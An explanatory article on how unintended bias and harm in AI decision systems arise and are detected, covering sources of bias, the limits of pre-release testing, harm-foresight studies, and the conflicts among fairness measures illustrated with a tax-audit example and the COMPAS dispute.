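# Designing AI systems so that unintended bias and harm can be detected and corrected

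## What are unintended bias and unintentional harm?

Banks, hospitals, employers, courts and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, a treatment, a job interview or bail, and whom or what to watch. An AI system has an unintended bias when it systematically treats some groups or cases differently from others in a way its makers did not choose and would not defend. Unintentional harm is injury, loss or unfair treatment that a system causes but nobody intended. Makers cannot foresee every such effect, so one response is to require them to build systems in which people can detect and correct bias and harm.

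The wording became prominent in October 2019, when the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, urged the department in its *AI Principles* to avoid "unintended bias" and build systems able to "detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption". The department adopted a reworded version in February 2020.

### From data to decision

Most of these systems learn from examples. For example, a bank that wants to predict which applicants will fail to repay collects records of past borrowers. Each record contains some facts known at the time of the loan, such as income, existing debts and years in the job, and a label stating whether the borrower defaulted. A learning algorithm searches the records for patterns that connect the facts to the label, and the result is a model. The model takes the facts about a new applicant and produces a score, in this case an estimate between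 0 and 1 of the probability of default. The bank turns scores into decisions by setting a threshold and refusing everyone whose score is above it.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in *Classification* that the best threshold depends on the loss from each kind of mistake. If the losses are equal, the best threshold is one half. Suppose turning away a good borrower costs the bank *a* and lending to a defaulter costs it *b*. For an applicant whose probability of default is *p*, refusal costs (1 − *p*)*a* on average and lending costs *pb*, so refusal is cheaper whenever *p* exceeds *a*/(*a* + *b*). If a default costs four times as much as a lost customer, the threshold falls to 0.2. The bank then refuses an applicant with a score of 0.25, even though three out of four people with that score would have repaid. The formula leaves out the losses to those three people unless someone adds them.

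Checking a model requires the ground truth, the correct answer to compare with its output, which is not always knowable. When a phone unlocks for its owner's face, the ground truth is whether the person holding it is the owner. Forecasts are harder to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of people whom a system scores as having a 0.7 probability of reoffending. The score can be accurate if seven in ten of them reoffend, whatever any one of them does. A bank also never learns whether the people it refused loans would have repaid.

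The recorded answer may also be a proxy for the one that matters. Data on reoffending usually record arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes, so a model can match its labels perfectly and still be wrong about who reoffends. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, warn that what developers treat as ground truth is an imperfect proxy in many settings.

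### Bias against which standard?

The word "bias" entered English through the game of bowls, where a ball with uneven weight rolls in a curve. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) retells that history and reviews 189 papers on bias in AI systems, 155 of which gave no working definition of the word or only a mathematical one.

*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) defines bias as "deviation from a standard". An estimate is statistically biased if it departs from a statistical standard, such as the true frequency of something in a population, and a judgement is morally biased if it departs from a moral norm. Legal, social and other kinds of bias are defined the same way.

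A model can have either statistical or moral bias without the other. UNIDIR's *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2018 primer from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes a loan model that accurately captures the patterns in its records, where race helps to predict default. The model is not statistically biased, but many countries forbid lenders to use race at all. Deleting race from the data is not enough, because address often correlates with race and the model can use that instead.

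The same primer gives the example of a warehouse that hires only people who can lift 40 kilograms. If more men than women pass the test, the workforce will not reflect the population, but UNIDIR sees no moral bias as long as the job requires that lifting. If the staff instead have hoists and seldom lift more than a small box, the same test excludes women needlessly.

Calling a system biased is not much use until someone names the standard it is judged against. For loans, jobs or bail, the law or a record of outcomes can supply one. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) objects that there is often no such standard for the general use of language models, the systems behind chatbots, because there is no decision to audit and no agreed neutral essay to compare a given essay with. It proposes asking instead what position a model's output reflects. The objection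 is strong for conversation and creative writing, but much weaker when an employer uses the same model to sort job applications, because there is then a decision to audit and a law that covers it.

### Where bias comes from

Danks and London trace bias to five sources, and the most familiar is training data. If a self-driving car is meant for use throughout the United States but its developers collect all their data in Pittsburgh, the car will learn Pittsburgh's driving habits and apply them in Phoenix.

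Algorithmic focus concerns which information the model uses. A lending model that uses an applicant's race where the law forbids it departs from the legal standard. But if race helps predict default in the records, leaving it out makes the model depart from the statistical standard, so the developers cannot satisfy both.

Algorithmic processing bias arises in the calculation itself. Many algorithms smooth their estimates so that a few unusual cases do not distort the model. If a hospital has treated only six patients with a rare condition, smoothing pulls the estimate for them towards the average for all patients. This makes predictions more stable overall but misstates the risk for any small group that truly differs from the average.

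Moving a system to a new context can cause problems even when the system itself hasn't changed. For example, an American car works as well as before when someone takes it to the United Kingdom, but it was designed for driving on the right, and people there drive on the left.

Users can also cause harm by misinterpreting the output of a model that has no fault. Suppose a monitoring system assigns each person a "surveillance value" that measures uncertainty about that person's identity. An officer who reads it as the probability that the person is a terrorist will pursue the wrong people.

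Whether a failure counts as a training data problem or a transfer problem depends on what the maker promised. If the maker had sold the car for worldwide use, its failure in Britain would count as a fault in the training data. The distinction affects whether the developer has to collect other data or the operator has to keep the car out of Britain.

Danks and London do not claim that their list is complete, and later work has added to it. Fazelpour and Danks add an earlier source, the choice of what to predict. For example, a university that defines "student success" by first-year grades may disadvantage minority students if they face extra difficulties that year. Using second-year grades might avoid this. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, include the evaluation stage. If the people in the test data differ from the people the system will affect, the test meant to detect bias can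 miss a disparity.

### Bias that somebody chose

Developers introduce some biases, such as smoothing, on purpose. Danks and London also describe a system that helps to allocate healthcare. If it were trained on accurate data about the present, it might perpetuate an unjust distribution of care, so its developers might train it on data that reflect the distribution they want, accepting a statistical bias to avoid a moral one. UNIDIR makes a similar case for giving applicants from poor homes bonus points in college admissions, because their low exam scores may reflect a lack of tutoring more than a lack of ability. The Defense Innovation Board wants military systems to be biased towards striking certain combatants and sparing civilians.

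A bias is not defensible just because it is deliberate. If a self-driving car protects its passengers ahead of pedestrians, people who believe all lives count equally will consider it biased, while people who believe passengers may come first will think it works properly. Measurement cannot settle that dispute, but makers can record which deviations they chose and why. Without such a record, someone who later finds a difference between groups cannot tell whether it is a design decision or a defect. A bias also stops being unintended if the makers discover it and leave it in place.

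### Harm with and without bias

Tantalaki and colleagues use a classification of AI harms that includes lost jobs and credit, services that work badly for some users, invasions of privacy, and demeaning portrayals of a group. Bias often causes these harms, but harm can occur without it.

A benefits formula with an arithmetical error that cuts every payment by a tenth leaves everyone who depends on the money worse off, without favouring any group. Fazelpour and Danks call this a non-comparative harm. Some definitions of bias include such harms. One from health research, quoted in *Bias by Design* (2025), covers systematic errors "to the potential detriment of all or some patients". Distinguishing bias from non-comparative harm is more useful for detection, because comparing groups, the usual way to look for bias, would not reveal the error in the benefits formula. Finding it requires a comparison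 with the ground truth, in this case what each person was due.

Real cases tend to involve both unintended bias and unintentional harm. In 2016 a judge ruled against an automated system that allotted disability benefits in Idaho under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. According to the Defense Innovation Board, the tool had flawed data and statistical errors, which can harm anyone, and produced disproportionate results for different populations.

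An arbitrary error can do serious harm if it is repeated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a hypothetical example in which several borrowers named Jamila in the training data happened to default, so the model gives the next Jamila a lower score. She can try another lender if only one bank uses the model, but if every lender uses it, or trains its own on the same data, she cannot borrow at all.

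Bias can also exist without much harm, because harm depends on how the output is used. Suppose a risk tool wrongly rates Black prisoners as dangerous more often than white prisoners. This error does grave harm if a high rating means more time in prison, but it may even benefit the prisoners it misclassifies if a high rating means an offer of helpful services. Detecting harm therefore requires examining how decisions affect people, as well as what the model outputs.

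### Unintended, unforeseen, unforeseeable

People easily confuse "we did not mean it" with "we could not have known". An effect is unintended if nobody meant to cause it, unforeseen if nobody responsible expected it, and unforeseeable if even a careful team could not have expected it with the knowledge available at the time.

The bank with its threshold at 0.2 knows that it will refuse many people who would have repaid. This effect is unintended, because the bank does not aim at it, but it is foreseen. The Defense Innovation Board cites an experimental recruitment model that Amazon dropped because it favoured men over women. The model was trained on ten years of job applications, most of them from men. In this case, presumably nobody involved expected the bias, but they could have predicted it by counting the applications by sex.

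Some bias is harder to foresee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the designers of an advertisement for careers in science and engineering meant it to reach both men and women, but it was shown to men more often. The researchers who studied it suspected that other advertisers had bid more for women's attention. If so, the bias came from other companies' bids, which the people who placed the advertisement did not control.

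Care before an AI system is released can address foreseeable bias and harm. To address the rest, people need to notice the effects once they happen and be able to correct them.

### Three separate abilities

Because of that dependence, the system must be designed so that people can detect the effect, trace its cause, and correct both the system and its past decisions. Detection means establishing from evidence that a bias or harm exists, how large it is and whom it affects. Tracing the cause is necessary for choosing a correction, since a remedy for one source of bias does not work against another. More data, for example, will not help an officer who misreads a score. Correction means changing the system or its use so that the harm stops, and fixing the decisions already made.

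An organization can detect bias in an AI system and still be unable to trace its cause or correct it. Suppose a lender buys a credit model from a supplier, tallies its decisions and finds that it refuses applicants from one district twice as often as applicants elsewhere with the same income and debts. The lender cannot trace the cause, because the supplier discloses only the scores. The cause might be the address, the type of job or a mistake in the district's data. The lender cannot change how the model scores people unless it gives up the model. It also cannot reopen old cases, because it deletes refused applications after three months.

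A rival lender has written its own model, with rules that fit on a single page. Its staff could explain any refusal and rewrite a faulty rule in an afternoon. But they don't count refusals by district, so they have no reason to look for a faulty rule.

Repairing a model does not correct its past decisions, which are easy to forget. The repaired model may score the next applicant properly, but the person refused last spring still has no loan. UNIDIR notes that bank employees are often not allowed to overrule the algorithm and that applicants may have no way to appeal. It also points out that people who never received a loan never had the chance to repay one, so the records the lender uses to build its next model contain no evidence that the refusals were wrong.

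## Why can designers not find every harm before release?

One argument for building AI systems that people can inspect and correct is that even careful work before release misses some harms. Some effects depend on how people use a system and appear only once many people use it. Tests can rule out frequent failures but not rare ones, and test cases differ from the cases the system will handle later. Asking people to imagine what might go wrong reveals some of the problems that tests miss. The system also gets harder to change as more people rely on it.

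### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling observe in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that researchers often cite this dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of his work, including his proposals for dealing with it.

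More study before release would not reveal every harm. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the effects of a technology become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. The hypothetical borrower Jamila, for example, is shut out of credit only if every bank adopts the model that underrates her. Testing the model before release could not reveal this harm, because the result would be the same however many banks later used it.

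The loss of control comes from what Collingridge called entrenchment. Suppose a bank starts using a model to score loan applications. Over five years, the bank lets go of the staff who used to judge them by hand and rebuilds its pricing and other software around the scores. If someone then finds a bias, the bank can't just switch the model off.

Collingridge mainly advised choosing options that stay cheap to correct. He defined the control cost of a decision as the cost of remedying it if it turns out to be a mistake. When nobody knows that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them wastes less money. He also favoured technologies where mistakes are discovered quickly and make little difference to the final result. Several options are better than one, and many small units are better than a few large ones. His case studies of inflexible technologies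 included nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle, which all had long lead times and needed a lot of capital and specialised infrastructure. Flexibility also costs money, because small units give up economies of scale.

A bank could follow this advice by starting with one branch, keeping the manual procedure running alongside the model, signing a contract it can cancel, and storing refused applications for years so that it can reopen them. These measures all cost money, and the bank might never find a fault to correct.

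Genus and Stirling criticise Collingridge for not explaining how to decide who counts as affected, or how those people could influence the decision. This is a serious gap, because a correction that is easy for the organisation making it may not help the people already harmed. A hospital may be able to withdraw a faulty diagnostic model in an afternoon, but that does nothing for a patient whose cancer it missed. Easy correction is a poor remedy for harms that nobody can undo, though it works well for job advertisements, where the next advertisement can go to a fairer audience.

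### What a clean test record proves

If a system's true rate of harm is *p*, the probability of seeing no harm in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When a team sees no harm, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with that result is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/*n*.

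Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the formula to surgeons, who may read that an operation has had no complications and conclude that it is safe. The formula works for *n* above 30. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate of harm could still be 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a million uses of the system would cause 1,000 harms.

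The formula gives a pessimistic limit, so the true rate may be far lower, or zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits makes the result even more pessimistic. But designers cannot tell from the absence of observed harm alone whether a system is harmless or harms one user in 5,000.

Testing works much better for common harms than for rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. If a model misbehaves on 1 prompt in 100, a test of 299 prompts has less than a 5% chance of finding no misbehaviour. AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 prompts. Telling a rate of 1 in 100 from 1 in 200 takes more evidence, and 458 prompts without misbehaviour shift the odds by a factor of ten towards the lower rate.

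A harm that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many tests to find. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure. It proposes instead to prove mathematically that, for most inputs, the program cannot fail, and to test only the rest. If the unproved inputs make up a share *w* of all use and the program fails on a fraction *q* of them, the overall failure rate is *wq*, which is small if *w* is small. This method needs an exact definition of failure, which a programmer can write for a sorting routine but would struggle to write for an unfair refusal of a loan.

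Harms that affect only some people are harder still to rule out. Suppose a team wants to test a system on every combination of five personal attributes, such as age band, region, ethnic group, education and type of work. If each attribute has four values, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and testing each one 3,000 times takes about 3 million tests. Even then, if the true rate of harm were 1 in 1,000 in every combination, about 50 of the 1,024 would show no harm in testing, by chance.

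Fewer tests are needed if each one counts towards all five attributes at once. With 12,000 tests spread evenly, every age band, region and so on gets its 3,000, which is enough if the attributes act separately. But each full combination of attributes gets only about 12 tests. If the system fails one in five people with a particular combination, there is a 7% chance that none of those tests will reveal the failure.

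### Why test cases differ from real use

The 3/*n* formula also assumes that the tests come from the same mix of cases as real use. Before release, developers have to guess that mix because there is no real use to draw from. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, give the example of programs that classify the sentiment of a text, which developers first built to assess product reviews and others later used to predict suicidal intent. Thousands of error-free tests on product reviews would give almost no evidence of how well the programs predict suicidal intent. Even if a system's purpose stays the same, the people and conditions it encounters can change after release, which is known as distribution shift.

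Reported AI harms often involve unplanned use. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) analysed the AI Incident Database, a public collection of alleged harms and near misses. Irresponsible or unintended use, or overreliance on the software, contributed to 30.9% of incidents. Unreliable models contributed to more than half, and 15.1% involved both problems.

Language models add another difficulty, because the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When models had to answer correctly across repeated runs and all the variants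 in a family, the average fell to 85.8%.

These results show that one correct answer is weak evidence about the next attempt, or about a slightly different question. They don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, and visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Running one prompt 3,000 times tests only one case. Testers need many different cases and several runs of each, which makes the numbers above larger.

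### How well do people predict harms?

A test can only find a harm that it measures, so somebody has to think of the harm first. In 2020 NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, began asking authors to describe the possible harmful consequences of their work. Boyarskaya and colleagues read the statements in 35 papers and found many of what the writer Arthur C. Clarke called failures of imagination. Some authors took "benefits" to mean benefits to companies or governments, and "harm" to mean war or mass disaster. Others put the responsibility on malicious users, or asserted that their work could do no harm. In the better statements, authors considered several groups of people and admitted uncertainty.

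The sample was small and came from the first year of a requirement that researchers had little practice meeting. Since then, developers have gained tools for identifying possible harms. *RiskLens* (2026) describes several, including AHA!, which uses language models to generate examples of how a system's failures could hurt particular people, and Farsight, which shows developers reports of past incidents relevant to the application they are building. Such tools can make a list of possible harms longer and more concrete, but they rely heavily on what people have already recorded or written about. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) argues that dealing with new or changing harms also takes speed and flexibility.

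In ECHO, a method that Tantalaki and colleagues published in 2025, people connect specific biases to specific harms. The researchers used two settings, medical diagnosis and hiring. For each setting, they combined five types of bias, such as unrepresentative data or use in a context the system was not designed for, with four parties, giving 40 short scenarios in total. In hiring, the parties were an applicant, marginalised groups of applicants, the developer and the company. After a one-hour lecture, 251 students each read two scenarios and picked up to two likely harms from a list. GPT-4 answered the same questions for all 40 scenarios.

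Most of the answers were unsurprising. Up to 80% of respondents expected damage to patients' health, depending on the bias, and up to 72% expected job applicants to lose opportunities. It would be more useful to know whether people expect different harms from different biases, because a developer could then see which flaw to fix first. The evidence for this was clear in only one of the eight combinations of setting and party, patient groups (*p* = 0.001). Four others had p-values between 0.07 and 0.10, which the researchers treat as tentative evidence. Chance alone would produce about one result below 0.10 in eight tests.

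The students also chose from a fixed list, so they could not report harms missing from it. Some selected "technology-facilitated violence" for scenarios that contained no violence. Tantalaki and colleagues describe the results as perceptions and did not compare them with harms that real diagnostic or hiring systems had caused. ECHO therefore shows that people can produce an organised set of expectations, but not that the expectations are accurate.

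*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers expected with 967 risks that researchers had identified and 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database. To find the developers' expectations, Rao and colleagues collected about 460,000 model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside their models, from the sharing site Hugging Face. They extracted 37,401 mentions of risk from these cards and sorted them into categories.

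Developers were more concerned with bias than the incident record would suggest. Discrimination and toxic content made up 44% of the risks they mentioned and 27% of recorded harms. For technical failures and limitations, the figures were 37% and 24%. The other categories show larger differences between the three groups:

| Type of risk or harm | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
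| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

The biggest gap is in malicious use, mostly fraud and manipulation. A fraudster intends the harm, so this is largely a separate problem from unintended bias. Naming bias as a category is much easier than predicting which people a system will treat worse, in what situation and by how much, so developers may anticipate bias less well than they first seem to. Many of the entries Rao and colleagues found were as vague as "makes mistakes".

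The comparison has other limits. It is between shares of all mentions and shares of all incidents, so it does not show whether predictions about a given model matched what that model later did. The incidents come largely from news reports, which tend to miss slow and diffuse harms, so researchers who worry about inequality may be right about harms the database barely records. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the underreporting of AI harms as systemic.

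The model cards also show that many developers made little effort to identify harms. Only 14% had a section on risks, and 52,983 of those 64,116 sections still contained the template's placeholder text.

### Were the harms really unforeseen?

If most developers never fill in the form, many "unforeseen" harms may have been foreseeable, or foreseen by somebody the developers did not ask. The bias in Amazon's recruitment model, for example, was foreseeable. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* concludes that some failures could have been prevented with research that already existed. Boyarskaya and colleagues ask *by whom* a harm is foreseeable. An applicant who uses a wheelchair may see at once what is wrong with a video interview that scores posture, while an engineering team might not think of it.

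Collingridge thought that experts tend to be too optimistic about the technologies they work on, especially when large organisations commission their advice, and that secrecy protects their mistakes from criticism. Genus and Stirling cite Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s, whose findings led to an erroneous limit for safe exposure. When one expert dominates a field in this way, people who disagree may be right but have no influence.

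However, hindsight makes warnings look better than they were. After a system fails, people look for someone who predicted it and usually find one, but they don't look for warnings about systems that turned out fine. To find out how well critics predict harm, researchers would have to collect dated warnings from before release and check every one, including warnings of harm that never happened. Rao and colleagues compared totals, which cannot show how well critics predict harm. Specific warnings also help more than general ones. A developer can test for "this will reject people with gaps in their work history, and most of them are mothers", while "this could discriminate" applies to almost any system that ranks people.

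The objection is right about many cases, so "nobody could have known" is not an acceptable excuse from a developer who didn't consult anyone. But it doesn't show that better listening would be enough, because no critic could have supplied the three million tests in the example above or known how many banks would buy the same model. Later detection also helps little if the organisation ignores what people tell it, as officials ignored complaints in several welfare scandals. Developers can reduce both problems by consulting affected people before release and keeping a dated record of each warning and their answer to it. If a harm then appears, investigators can check whether somebody predicted it and why the developers went ahead.

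### What early assessment can still achieve

Developers can see that a project is a bad idea without predicting a particular harm. They may only need to know that the system will make many errors and that each error will have serious consequences. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a method. Before building anything, a team compares the performance the task requires with the performance it can realistically expect, given the data and the difficulty of the problem. Moderately accurate speech recognition is good enough for a voicemail transcript, because the reader can usually work out what the caller meant, but not for a court record, where the exact words matter.

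To develop the method, the researchers reviewed 774 cases (261 kinds of AI harm and 513 other applications from industry and everyday use). They identified factors, such as poor data, that widen the gap between required and achievable performance, and arranged them in seven charts on which a team can place a proposed system. They left out deliberate misuse. As a preliminary check, they have so far tried the charts on six case studies. The charts are based partly on known failures, so it is easier to use them to explain such failures than to predict new ones.

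Designers using the method can conclude that nobody should build the system. Saxena and colleagues argue that most fairness researchers assume a flawed system needs fixing and never consider whether it should exist. They point to early tools for predicting which children would suffer maltreatment. Critics objected because errors could be so harmful, and developers moved towards preventive systems with lower risks. Fixing a system later may not work, since attempts to remove bias can make it worse when the data are severely biased.

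Rejecting a project is easy at this stage, which is the favourable side of Collingridge's dilemma. His advice also suggests that uncertainty about how often a system will cause harm is a reason not to build it if nobody could undo the harm. If people can notice and reverse the errors quickly, the same uncertainty is a reason to start small.

There is some evidence that companies would accept such a step. In *Making the Right Thing* (Jung, Saxena et al., 2025), professionals compared AI ideas by their technical, financial and ethical risks, their benefits, and whether users would accept them. The researchers wanted a process that could sort 10 to 20 ideas in two hours or less. The professionals were open to discussing ethical risks this early, and they picked out ideas with low risk and high benefit. Because the exercise ended with choosing an idea, it can't show whether the product would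 have been harmless. The professionals also said they don't often brainstorm new products in their jobs, which left the researchers wondering who does and would therefore be in a position to say no.

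## How is bias measured, and what can the numbers miss?

Teams usually look for bias by counting a system's results separately for each group and comparing the counts. They can count several kinds of results, and a system can treat groups equally by one measure and unequally by another. Usually no change to the system can make it treat them equally by every measure. A comparison can also show no difference when the system is biased.

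### Five measures and an example

Suppose a tax office uses a system to choose which returns to investigate, and wants to know how it treats two groups of 1,000 taxpayers. In the first group, 200 returns contain a serious error, so the base rate is 20%. In the second, 100 do, so the base rate is 10%. In each group, the system flags 60% of the faulty returns, and half of the returns it flags are faulty.

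| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty returns, flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Faulty returns, missed | 80 | 40 |
| Correct returns, wrongly flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Correct returns, left alone | 680 | 840 |

Four common measures are fractions of these counts:

| Measure | Formula | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | all flags ÷ everyone | 24% | 12% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | wrong flags ÷ all correct returns | 15% | 6.7% |
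| False negative rate (FNR) | missed faulty returns ÷ all faulty returns | 40% | 40% |
| Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV) | right flags ÷ all flags | 50% | 50% |

Calibration concerns the score behind the flag. If *S* is the score and *Y* = 1 means that the return is faulty, the score is calibrated by group when P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*) is the same in both groups for every *s*. A stricter version also requires the score to equal this probability, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 in each group have a faulty return.

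Calibrated scores can still give unequal precision between groups. Suppose the office flags everyone who scores above 0.4. If half the flagged people in one group score 0.5 and half score 0.9, precision in that group is 70%. If all the flagged people in the other group score 0.5, precision is 50%.

In the example, a person in the first group who filled in the return correctly is more than twice as likely to be investigated as a person in the second group who did so, yet an official who looks only at precision or missed errors will conclude that the system treats the groups alike. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows that if a flag brings a fixed penalty, the average difference in harm between people in the two groups who did nothing wrong is the penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If an investigation delays a refund by 12 weeks, the average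 delay for people with correct returns is 1.8 weeks in the first group and 0.8 weeks in the second.

To fill in the first table, the office has to investigate a random sample of the returns it didn't flag.

### Why the measures conflict

The four fractions depend on one another. Let *p* be a group's base rate. The right flags make up a share *p*(1 − FNR) of the group, and the wrong flags a share (1 − *p*)FPR. By the definition of precision, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each right one. So (1 − *p*)FPR = *p*(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV, and dividing by 1 − *p* gives Chouldechova's equation:

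FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is 0.25 × 1 × 0.6 = 15% for the first group and 0.111 × 1 × 0.6 = 6.7% for the second. Two groups with the same precision and false negative rate but different base rates must have different false positive rates, unless the system's flags are always right, in which case both rates are zero.

A more accurate system narrows the gap between the two groups' false positive rates but does not change their ratio. With 90% precision, the rates in the example fall to 1.7% and 0.7%, less than one percentage point apart, but people with correct returns in the first group are still 2.25 times as likely to be suspected.

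The tax office could close the gap by giving up equality somewhere else. If it keeps precision at 50% and lowers the first group's false positive rate to 6.7%, it can find only 53 of that group's 200 faulty returns, down from 120. It could instead raise the second group's false positive rate to 15% as well. Both error rates would then match, but precision in the second group would drop to 31%, and 75 more people would face a needless investigation with no benefit to the first group. Chouldechova thinks it may sometimes be best to let precision differ, for example by setting a separate threshold for each group, because even a small difference makes many more combinations of error rates possible.

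Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated in the strict sense within each group, people who have the property get the same average score in both groups, and people who lack the property also get the same average score in both groups. No scoring method can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

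The reason is algebraic. Let *y* be the average score of people with faulty returns and *x* the average score of people with correct ones, the same in both groups. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate *p*, so *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, which rearranges to *x*/(1 − *y*) = *p*/(1 − *p*). The left side is the same for both groups, but the right side differs if the base rates do. Calibration and equal averages are then compatible only if *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which means every faulty return scores 1 and every correct one scores 0.

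When base rates are equal, all three conditions can hold at once, but the simplest way to meet them is to give everybody the base rate as a score, which is useless. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, so replacing the software with human judges would not avoid the conflict.

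A gap in false positive rates alone therefore doesn't show that somebody built the system badly. The gap is still a problem, because the people in the 15% are under investigation for nothing, and the office can choose a different balance or a milder consequence for a flag.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Both results came out of an argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Among defendants who did reoffend, white defendants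 were more likely to have a low-risk rating.

Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the scores were calibrated. Chouldechova confirmed all of these findings on ProPublica's data for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. In these data, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. If precision and false negative rates were equal for both groups, this difference would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was higher, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended than of the white defendants who did.

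Differences in criminal history explain only some of the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. They were still 1.72 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found an important mistake in ProPublica's datasets on reoffending within two years, which many other researchers had reused. The exact base rates are therefore doubtful, but the measures conflict whenever base rates differ, whatever their exact values.

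### Who should choose the measure?

Mathematics can show the trade-offs between fairness measures, but people still have to choose which to use. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one" and argues that the effect of a score depends on how people use it. A gap in false positive rates between groups matters most when people who are flagged face a penalty. Equal selection rates make sense for hiring or university admissions, where the law may require them, but she finds them hard to justify for predicting crime.

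Some researchers choose a measure of bias based on the system's purpose. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied software that picks patients for extra care. The software was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs, so they checked whether patients with the same score were equally ill. This is a good rule when everyone agrees on the purpose, but in the COMPAS case they did not. Judges want a rating to mean the same thing for every defendant, while defendants who will not reoffend want an equal chance of a low rating.

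Others would involve the people the decisions affect. Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)* includes a 2020 article in which researchers Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus propose a rotating panel of stakeholders from several fields to investigate algorithmic decisions. They also describe the 80% rule, a measure the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has already chosen, which says that the hiring rate for any group should be at least 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

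Even a fixed rule leaves a choice about which outcome to count. If the tax office borrowed the 80% rule and counted the people it did not flag, the rates would be 76% and 88%, and the system would pass because 76 is 86% of 88. If it counted the people it flagged, the rates would be 24% and 12%, and the system would fail because 12 is only 50% of 24.

A panel may not agree on a measure, since taxpayers with correct returns and people who depend on the revenue want different errors kept low. But it has an advantage over letting the supplier choose, because almost any system passes some measure, and a supplier who chooses after seeing the results can nearly always report a pass. Whoever chooses should do so before the test and write down the reason.

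### Subgroups that nobody tested

Suppose the office has picked a measure and finds no gap between men and women, or between Black and white taxpayers. The system could still be extremely unequal, as Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) explain in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Imagine equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a system that flags all the Black men and white women and nobody else. The flag rate is 50% for men, women, Black people and white people, even though every Black man is flagged and no Black woman is.

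The remedy is to compare many subgroups and report the worst result. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) gives the condition for selection rates as

max |P(flag | in *c*) − P(flag | not in *c*)| ≤ ε

where the maximum runs over every subgroup *c* on the list and ε is the largest gap the tester will accept. It also reports that models which common bias-reduction methods had made equal for single groups often failed this condition for combinations of groups.

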